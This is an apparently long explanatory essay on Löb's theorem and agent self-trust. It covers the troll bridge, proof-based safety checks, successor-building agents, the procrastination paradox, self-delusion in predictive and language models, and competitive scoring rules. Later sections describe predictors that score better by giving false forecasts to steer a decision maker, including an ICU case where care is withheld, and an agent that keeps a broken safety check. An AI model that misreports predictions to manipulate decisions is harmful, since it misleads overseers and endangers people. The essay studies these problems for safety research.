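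Another commenter says that the agent reaches a conclusion only an observer should draw. Someone who knows its source code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but while the agent is deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agrees and says this is the fault he wants to expose. But he reports that some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept that the agent's choice controls whether arithmetic is consistent. They consider the problem unfair and the reasoning sound.

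Others suggest that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski replies that an agent usually decides better after more thought, and that this proof is so short that an agent that stopped early enough to miss it would often stop too early on other problems. Another objection is that an agent with limited time might cross because it hasn't found the proof. Demski answers that bounded versions of Löb's theorem should extend the argument to such agents under suitable assumptions, though he grants that a limited search may not find the right proof.

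Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) rejects the argument's step from "the agent proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross". On this view, counterfactual beliefs are subjective, like probabilities, and a few coherence rules constrain them without determining a single answer. An agent's estimate of what would happen if it crossed may therefore differ from what it can prove about crossing. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski says that the agent can base this estimate on experience, such as having crossed many similar bridges safely, and accepts that the estimate will then disagree with logical implication.

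Such an agent relies on its record, as the walker did, but that record remains a guide as long as the agent keeps crossing for the same reason.

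## Why a proof-based agent cannot certify its own safety check

The walker's reliability premise became false when she stopped looking. A designer might try to prevent this by building an agent that never skips its safety check. Suppose a delivery robot takes an action only after it finds a proof, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. T contains Peano arithmetic and axioms that describe the robot's program and the roads. If T is sound, every action the robot takes is safe, so the reliability premise is true of the robot, but the robot can't prove that premise.

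Suppose a predictor tells the robot that it will take action *b* tomorrow. The robot has not yet looked for a proof that *b* is safe. It reasons:

1. I will do *b*.
2. I do *b* only if T proves "*b* is safe".
3. So T proves "*b* is safe".
4. So *b* is safe.

The robot can get step 2 from its own source code. Step 4 also needs the premise that if T proves "*b* is safe", then *b* is safe. This is one instance of the soundness schema, which consists of the statements □P → P for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it also proves P. The robot can therefore take step 4 only if T already proves that *b* is safe, in which case it doesn't need the prediction.

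An engineer with good reason to think T is sound can take step 4, just as the bystander at the kerb could infer from the walker's habits that the road was clear.

The instance of the schema in which P is "0 = 1" shows most simply why T can't prove every instance. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends the result to every sentence that T doesn't prove.

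The restriction applies only to proofs the robot hasn't seen. If someone hands it a finished proof that *b* is safe, it can check each line and accept the conclusion.

### Adding the premise as an axiom

The designers might give the robot the missing premise by extending T to a system T* with a new axiom for every sentence P, "if T* proves P, then P". When P is "driving off the bridge is safe", this axiom is what Löb's theorem requires, so T* proves P. The robot finds the proof and drives off the bridge. T* proves every other sentence in the same way, including 0 = 1, so every action passes the robot's check.

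If the designers add only one such axiom, the one about driving off the bridge, the extended system still proves that driving off it is safe.

Designers can work around a system T's inability to prove its own soundness by adding the axiom "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P. If T is sound, so is this stronger system, T+1. But an agent that acts on proofs in T+1 needs to know that T+1 is sound, and T+1 can't prove that.

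A cautious-looking definition fails too. Suppose the robot may take any "acceptable" action, where an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition implies that if T proves an action acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, whether or not it is safe. A proof that an action is acceptable therefore need not depend on a proof that it is safe.

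### Claims that come true when endorsed

T can sometimes prove □P → P because a proof of P would make P true, as with the agent that does whatever it proves it will do. In *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, Alpay and Alakkad (2025) apply this to a policy for endorsing claims, where endorsing a claim works like proving it. By their self-endorsement theorem, a policy that can prove "if I endorse this claim, it is true" will endorse the claim. They warn that someone could exploit this with a risky claim that becomes true once the policy endorses it.

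The theorem is correct, because it is Löb's theorem with "endorses" in place of "proves", but the proof given for it is invalid. The proof derives "if the policy endorses the claim, then the policy endorses the claim" and concludes that the policy endorses the claim. By the same reasoning, "if it is raining, then it is raining" would show that it is raining. The proof also goes from "the policy proves that it endorses the claim" to "the policy proves the claim", although the rule cited permits only the reverse. The standard proof of Löb's theorem, which uses a self-referring sentence, supplies the missing argument.

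The danger depends on whether endorsing a claim can make it true. Endorsing "the bridge will hold" does not strengthen the bridge, so a sound policy can't prove the required conditional unless it can already prove that the bridge will hold. But endorsing "this lorry has permission to cross" may give the lorry permission, which makes the claim true even though the bridge may still collapse. Alpay and Alakkad recommend that policies require independent justification for what they endorse, which here would mean inspecting the bridge.

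### Agents that build successors

In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a variant of the robot's problem in which an agent builds a slightly better version of itself, which builds a better one in turn. They call this tiling because the design should repeat from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

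The parent can establish by reading its child's program that the child takes an action only after proving in T that the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing important. To conclude that the action will in fact do one of these things, the parent needs the soundness schema for T, which states that if T proves a sentence, that sentence is true. If the parent also reasons in T, it faces the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove every instance of its own soundness schema.

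The parent could avoid the obstacle by working out every action the child will take and proving each one safe, but a child that predictable is hardly more capable than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want the parent to approve the child on general grounds, for example by verifying that its motors move only when it has a valid proof. They call this the Vingean principle. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the aim as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent.

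One reader suggested that the parent need only check that the child has the same rule and will build only children that have it too. The parent can do this, but this check guarantees only that each descendant will have a proof before it acts, not that what it proves is true. The reader also acknowledged that the rule would stop later generations from improving their logic.

### Ways round the obstacle

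The simplest solution is to give each child a weaker system. T+1 proves that T is sound, T+2 proves that T+1 is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T+3 can therefore build a child that uses T+2. Its great-grandchild uses T and can't approve a child with the same system. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any sequence of falling levels ends after finitely many steps.

The children also lose mathematical ability. In a puzzle called the hydra game, a player cuts off the heads of a monster that grows new ones, and every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic can prove this separately for hydras of each height, but it can't prove it for all heights at once. A stronger system that accepts those separate results as true can prove the general claim, but a descendant that uses plain Peano arithmetic can't.

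Another approach reverses the series so that each system T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on proves the next one sound, and the series never runs out. The simplest version fails because T₀ can show that its own proofs are also valid in T₁. Since T₀ proves T₁ sound, it then proves its own soundness, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent this by limiting when one system accepts another's theorems. Tₙ accepts a theorem of Tₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of set theory. A computer can check this condition for any particular *n*, so each agent can approve the next. But T₀ can't prove that the condition holds for every *n*, and it would need that proof to apply its own proofs throughout the series.

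The drawback is that T₀ proves a false statement. It can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every *n*, so it proves that the condition fails for some *n*. That would mean ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a more general theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series extending Peano arithmetic proves the next one sound, all the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. If ZF is consistent, T₀'s supposed contradiction can exist only at one of these extra numbers.

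Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a single system with an unspecified number *k*. If *k* is above zero and the system proves a statement, an agent may accept that statement with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. For example, if a child agent proves that an action is safe for *k* days, its parent agent can conclude that the action is safe for *k* − 1 days.

Suppose *k* is 10. A child that starts on day 2 proves that its action is safe for ten days, up to day 11. The parent can rely on only nine of them, up to day 10, but together with day 1 they make up the parent's own ten days. Each generation uses the same *k*, so the guarantee doesn't shrink. The designers can show that *k* could consistently be any number, however large. But the agent can't prove that *k* is even above zero, and it isn't clear what *k* should mean to an agent making a decision.

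An agent could instead rely on probabilities. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues proposed a system that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

Such an agent cannot know those probabilities exactly. Take the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the agent knew the exact probability it gave this sentence, that probability would be wrong, just as any forecast announced to Bob, the rebellious test subject, is wrong. The proposed system avoids this by letting the agent know its probabilities as closely as it likes, but never exactly. No real computer could run the system, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had no design for an agent that used it.

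### Giving up self-knowledge

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) considers knowledge and belief instead of proof. In standard logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. The first rule has the same form as the soundness schema, and the second is one of the facts needed to prove Löb's theorem. An agent that followed both rules and could understand self-referring sentences would therefore "know" every sentence, true or false. Ahrenbach finds a similar failure in standard logics of belief, which require consistent beliefs.

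Ahrenbach proposes two logics that drop the second rule, so an agent may know or believe something without knowing or believing that she does. In the first, she believes a claim only if her knowing it is compatible with her other beliefs. In the second, her knowing it need only be compatible with what she knows. He shows that the proof of Löb's theorem fails for belief in these logics.

However, this doesn't make knowledge safe. Both logics still say that whatever the agent knows is true and that she knows everything the logic proves. Consider the sentence "I do not know this sentence":

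1. If she knew it, it would be true, so she would not know it. So she does not know it.
2. That is what the sentence says, so the logic has proved the sentence.
3. She knows everything the logic proves, so she does know it.

Steps 1 and 3 contradict each other, and neither uses the rule that Ahrenbach removed. So his logics are inconsistent for an agent that can form this sentence, unless he also restricts one of the remaining rules. He considers giving up the rule that knowledge is true, but says this would need a substantial philosophical defence. The argument doesn't work for belief, because beliefs can be false, which is also why the robot can't infer that *b* is safe from the fact that it will believe so.

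### The procrastination paradox

Even if an agent can trust its successors completely, it may never achieve its goal. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button at some point. A press on any day is worth 1, and no press at all is worth 0. The agent leaves the button alone whenever it can prove that this will still lead to a press. On the first day, it reasons:

1. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it, and will first prove that its choice leads to a press.
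2. Whatever tomorrow's version proves is true.
3. So if I leave the button today, a later version will press it.
4. So I can leave the button today.

The next day's version and every version after it reason the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Each version relies on the next, rather like the walker and the bystander who each step into the road because the other does.

On any given day, a later version of the agent might still press the button, so the agent never observes anything that refutes its belief that the button will be pressed. Its proof system can therefore be consistent even though it proves something false. In a nonstandard model, the press could happen on a day whose number is larger than every ordinary natural number.

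A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* says that the mistake is to reason from each version to the next without a base case. If there is a deadline on day 30, that day's version can't leave the button to a successor, so it has to press it. Earlier versions can then safely rely on it. A series of ever weaker systems also provides a base case. If the agent starts with T+30 on day 1 and moves down one level each day, it reaches T on day 31. That version can't prove its successor's system sound, so it has to press the button.

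Fallenstein has suggested limiting agents to goals for which events in the distant future make little difference. The original goal, for someone to press the button sooner or later, breaks this rule because pressing it after a million years is worth as much as pressing it today, while never pressing it is worth nothing. If the value of a press halved every day, the agent would press now, since pressing would be worth 1 and waiting at most 0.5, but it would no longer have the original goal.

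### Whether soundness is enough without a proof

One participant in a forum discussion argued that the Löbian obstacle is not a real obstacle. An agent that acts on proofs in T already assumes that T is sound. T can't prove this itself, because soundness concerns how its symbols relate to the world. But if T is sound, the agent is right to trust it, and can equally trust other agents' proofs in T.

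Demski asked what the agent would do differently because it believes T is sound. If the belief doesn't affect its reasoning, the 2013 results still apply. If it does, adding the belief to T as an axiom produces T+1. The agent can then trust agents that use T, but not agents that share its belief that T is sound, including its own later versions.

The participant accepted Löb's theorem and the 2013 proofs, and disputed only their relevance. On this view, the parent needs only valid proofs in T from the child, whatever else the child believes. This works when the parent has a finished proof to check, but not when it must approve the child before either of them has seen the proofs the child will act on. A parent that acts only on proofs needs a proof that building the child is safe, and an unproved belief in T can't supply one, even if the belief is correct.

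Demski agreed that another kind of process, such as reinforcement learning, could decide when the agent relies on logic. He considered this response legitimate but thought it would not satisfy people who want to use logic to describe how the agent makes decisions.

Some designs may not need a general answer. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, would rather study systems in which part of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest becomes very capable. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, and argues that people could then prove properties of the whole system even though it can change. A fixed program could check each proof as it arrived, without trusting proofs it hadn't seen. People would still need their own reasons to trust the checker, and the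 system could not improve it.

### Trusting a later choice

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with expected value. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. The paper studies this kind of trust for two versions of updateless decision theory and describes its results as mathematical sketches.

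An agent that follows the later version, UDT 1.1, chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy in which the agent rewrites its own program, another policy can produce the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, both policies have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in advance and doesn't have to trust a later self to make any.

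UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which can cause coordination problems. In one example, an agent chooses a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so the theorem for UDT 1.0 has to assume these problems don't arise.

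The theorem also assumes what Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the agent currently estimates that the best action available tonight is worth 10. The assumption requires, roughly, that the agent expect at least 10 if it lets its later self choose tonight. If it expected only 8, because it thought its later self might choose badly, it could prefer to commit to that action now. With this assumption and a few others, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know what its later self will do.

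Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. They also call their limits on self-modification severe, since each modification can change only one later choice and can't force further modifications.

The assumption allows the agent to overestimate how well its later self will choose. An agent that expects 15 from tonight's version of itself satisfies the assumption even if that version will choose something worth −100. The theorem therefore shows only that the agent has no reason, by its own estimates, to change how it will choose, not that those choices will be safe. An agent could leave a broken safety check alone because it mistakenly thinks the check works.

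*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to underestimate its later self by a limited amount. If the agent expects its later self to achieve 8 instead of 10, modifying itself can look better than staying unchanged by at most 2, because the later steps of the proof don't magnify the error. This apparent advantage disappears only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for every later choice that a modification could affect. Learning this may be difficult because, as Demski and colleagues point out, an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in any finite time.

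## Predictive models that treat their own actions as evidence

The walker and her predictor were separate, but a single system can both predict and act. If a developer trains a model to predict an expert's next action, and a machine carries out each predicted action, the model has become an agent. A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess this way. A language model writes in a similar way, by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text.

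An expert may act on facts that are missing from the records a model learned from. While the model only observes the expert, it can infer those facts from the expert's actions, as a bystander who sees someone cross a road can infer that it is clear. Once the model chooses the actions itself, they no longer depend on those facts. If it still treats them as the expert's actions, it will draw conclusions that nobody has checked.

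In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this mistake self-delusion. They credit earlier work with noticing it, and explain how it arises and how to avoid it.

### Two ways to update on an action

In the simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. They show the expert opening each box half the time and always finding the prize.

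Now the model has to choose. It predicts each box with probability 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1.

If it conditions on this choice, it treats the choice as something it observed the expert do. The expert would open box 1 with probability 1 if the prize were there and 0 if it were not, so Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 given box 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

If it treats the choice as an intervention, it takes into account that it picked at random, and would have picked box 1 half the time wherever the prize was:

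P(prize in 1 given do(box 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Only conditioning changes the model's belief about where the prize is. If the model had picked box 2, conditioning would have made it just as certain that the prize was in box 2, much as the hiker became certain of whichever path she heard announced.

Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. If it treated its choice as an intervention, it learns that the prize is in box 2. If it conditioned on its choice, it had given finding the frog a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule gives no updated belief. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent should condition on observations but treat its own actions as interventions, so that it learns from the results of its actions and not from having taken them.

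Applying the rule requires knowing what causes what. If someone puts the prize in whichever box the model chooses, choosing box 1 causes the prize to be there. The records could look the same whether or not the choice determines where the prize goes, so they aren't enough on their own to determine which update is right.

The two updates agree when the model's observations include the otherwise hidden fact. A robot trained on records of the walker's crossings would be open to self-delusion if the records left out the traffic, but not if they included everything she saw. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings.

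### When feedback fails to correct the mistake

Self-delusion can last when outcomes are noisier. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model isn't given this information, so it starts by assigning each machine a 20% chance of being the best.

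Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is only a third as likely on the best machine as on another, so the odds of machine 3 being the best, compared with any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. The probability drops from 20% to about 8%. But a model that conditions on its own play also multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 when it is the best. The odds therefore double, and the model's probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33% even though it lost.

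In one of the three simulated runs where the model conditioned on its own plays, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only 5 times and was not the best. It settled on a different bad machine in the second run and, by chance, on the best one in the third. When the model treated its plays as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Six short runs are a small sample, but the difference can be explained by the arithmetic.

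The successful method draws a guess about which machine is best from the current probabilities, then acts as the expert would if that guess were right. The model therefore keeps trying other machines while it is unsure.

Ortega and colleagues propose training a model to behave this way by letting it choose its own action and continuing from there. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done, and training makes the model more likely to predict that action. The expert has to be available throughout, because no number of recordings is enough. If the model opens box 1 when the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened if box 1 had been opened. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help either, because the prize is in box 1 in all of those.

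### The stock trader and the padlock

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, use the term "auto-suggestive delusion" and illustrate it with a stock trader. The trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model trained on the trades and profits, but not on what the trader knew, correctly learns that this trader profits from every purchase and every sale.

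If the model trades on its own predictions, and rises and falls are equally likely, it loses money half the time but still predicts a profit from every trade. It uses the trader's reliability premise without the safety check that made the premise true. A larger model or more records of the trader wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the trader as well as the records allow.

As a remedy, Douglas and colleagues study retraining the model on the recorded results of its own actions. Half of its purchases would lose money, so it would learn that buying without the trader's knowledge pays off half the time. This doesn't require an expert who knows the hidden facts, but someone has to pay for the losing trades.

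One test of the remedy used a game with a padlock that has 15 two-way switches. The player flips one switch per turn until all 15 match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are chosen at random each time. A small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, was first trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code. It was then trained on its own games, with those where the lock stayed shut labelled as failures.

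The delusion measure in the table compares the model's probability that the lock is now open with the true probability, and is zero when the two are equal.

| Training | Delusion measure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Experts' games, then its own | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Games of random moves only | Not given | 0.05% |

Training on its own games made the model about eight times less deluded by this measure, but hardly any better at opening the lock. A player who flips each of the last five switches at most once can try at most 6 of their 32 combinations, and so can open the lock at most 19% of the time. The model's success rates before and after this training are both just below that. The retrained model seems to have learned mainly that its attempts often fail, rather than to keep trying other combinations.

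### Expecting someone else to finish the job

A model can also be wrong about who will take its later actions. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and introduce it with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses.

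Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Of those who start with a diamond, a quarter play two more diamonds and win, while half of those who start with a heart win. One in three winners therefore started with a diamond, so if a user asks the model to act like a winner, it will start with a diamond only a third of the time.

The model would have won every time it started with a diamond, since all the winners who started that way went on to play two more. It avoids the diamond because the random players who started with one usually failed to play the other two. Professor Procrastinate had good reason to allow for his own later failure, but this model allows for failures that only other players would make. Self-delusion made the stock-trading model overconfident, while incoherence tends to make a model too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row.

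Retraining on its own winning games fixes this gradually. The odds of starting with a diamond double each time:

| Version of the model | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First, trained on random players | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Third | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Fourth | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in games with finitely many states, actions and rounds, where the only reward is a win at the end. The starting policy must give every action some chance in every situation, and the model must learn each new set of games perfectly.

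One experiment used noughts and crosses, with an opponent who moved at random. The model first learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played as if predicting a winner. It was then retrained twice on 10,000 of its own games. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its score when it moved second rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there, even though the model moved first in all the retraining games.

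Their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily. In games where the model moved first, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but the experiment supports the claim about better play more strongly than it supports the explanation for it.

### Evidence from current language models

Both papers suggest that language models mistakenly treat their own words as evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it to tacos and the assistant agrees, but when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers, as if its earlier answer were evidence about the menu. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Most people who name an author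 have looked the name up, so once the name is in the text, the model may infer that Maxwell is the author.

Neither paper tested this on full-scale language models. To test it directly, researchers would withhold a fact from a model, let it act, and check whether its own action changed the probability it assigned to that fact. Nobody appears to have published such a test on the language models of 2025 or 2026, though several studies have found related effects.

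Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the simple task of keeping a running total over many turns. They rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the researchers counted an answer as correct if it added properly to a wrong total. The effect was no smaller in larger models, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. The errors may lower accuracy because the model treats them as evidence of a careless author and so predicts more errors. That would be closer to predictor-policy incoherence than to self-delusion, because the task hides no facts from the model.

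*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) also found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported. The increase was 1.08-fold in the smallest model of one family and 1.71-fold in a larger one. A difficult topic could produce runs of unsupported claims without any self-delusion, so Chakrabarti also looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This fits the Maxwell example, but difficulty can also vary within an answer, so it may still explain some of the effect.

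*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that language models tend to stick to an earlier answer when they can see it and know that it is their own. When told that it came from another model, they changed their answers 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden, which is not a significant difference. Under Ortega's rule, a model should instead give no weight to its own earlier answer, which adds nothing to the information used to produce it, but should consider another model's answer because it might contain new information.

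To follow the rule against treating its own actions as evidence, a model must first be able to tell its own words from everyone else's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models can do this after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These models were much less uncertain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing other models' text. A model without post-training showed no such difference. Recognizing its own words would allow a model to stop counting them as evidence, but the finding doesn't show that models do this. A model could become more confident after its own words because it takes them as evidence. The paper also notes that the models tested were well behind the most capable ones.

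### Asking what each action would lead to

One can ask a predictor what would follow from each action, as the hiker could, instead of which action an agent will take. This does not prevent self-delusion, since a model trained only on the stock trader's records would predict a profit from both buying and selling.

Even a predictor that can work out the right answers may score better by giving wrong ones. The decision maker takes only one action, so nobody scores the predictions about the others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with an earlier example from Othman and Sandholm. Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25%, and the decision maker takes whichever has the higher predicted chance of success. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better.

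- If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes A, and the expected score is −0.693.
- If it says that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes B, and the expected score is −0.562.

The lie pays because B's result is easier to predict, and nobody discovers it because nobody tries A.

In another of Hudson's examples, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without this care and 20% with it. A predictor that gives a single forecast scores best with exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care. If the hospital asks for separate forecasts with and without extra care, the predictor scores best with a correct forecast of 90% without it and a false forecast of more than 90% with it. The hospital then withholds care that could have saved the patient, and the predictor's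 expected score is −0.325, higher than the −0.500 it would get from accurate forecasts.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is a general problem for a single predictor. If the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, it can't guarantee that a decision maker who takes the action that looks best will take the best one. One solution is to choose at random among all the actions, so that every prediction has some chance of being tested, but that means sometimes taking terrible actions. Another is to reward the predictor according to how good the result is, which requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome.

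### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson shows that making two or more predictors compete can solve the problem. Each predictor's score is its ordinary score minus the average of the others' scores. For each action, the decision maker considers only the most favourable prediction, then takes the action that looks best.

Suppose both predictors falsely report that A succeeds 20% of the time. The decision maker takes B, both predict B equally well, and each scores zero. If one of them switches to the honest 50%, the decision maker takes A. The honest predictor's ordinary score is then −0.693 and the other's is −0.916, so the honest predictor gains 0.223 and the other loses the same amount. The shared false report is therefore unstable, since either predictor gains by switching to the honest one. Exaggerating B's chances also puts a predictor at a disadvantage. If one reports that B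 succeeds 60% of the time, the decision maker takes B, and an honest rival scores better.

A predictor no longer gains by steering the decision maker towards a predictable action, because doing so raises every predictor's ordinary score and the increases cancel out. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives predictors the right incentive, so they are unlikely to acquire it by accident.

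The result assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its own predictions alone. Predictors also have only a weak incentive to be honest about untaken actions. In the example, a predictor could say that B succeeds 10% of the time instead of 25% without losing anything, since the decision maker would take A anyway. If the decision maker is willing to choose at random among a few acceptable actions, honesty about all of those becomes strictly better than lying, and the decision maker doesn't have to risk the terrible ones.

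Each predictor must also treat the others' answers as fixed. Two copies of one program might instead follow functional decision theory and conclude that they will always answer alike. Neither would then expect to gain by being the only honest one. Each scores zero whether both lie or both tell the truth, so the competition would no longer give them a reason to be honest.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a decision maker relied on a model's predictions. With ordinary scoring, the model got better at predicting the outcome of whichever action the decision maker took, but worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions, because it learned to steer the choice. The decision maker's results soon stopped improving. With competitive scoring, the predictions and the results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation that a model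 had already learned. Hudson has not yet tried the method on real-world data.

The actions also need precise descriptions. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the prediction can still influence what she orders, and therefore whether the prediction comes true. Describing each meal separately removes that influence but creates many more options. Hudson shows that the decision maker can search them by repeatedly splitting them in half and comparing the halves, so a thousand options need only about ten comparisons.

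Competition rewards predictors for reporting their predictions honestly, but it can't supply information that all of them lack. Two models trained on the stock trader's records would both predict a profit from every trade, so neither would outscore the other when a trade lost money. To do better, one of them would first have to learn what happens when someone who lacks the trader's knowledge makes the trades.
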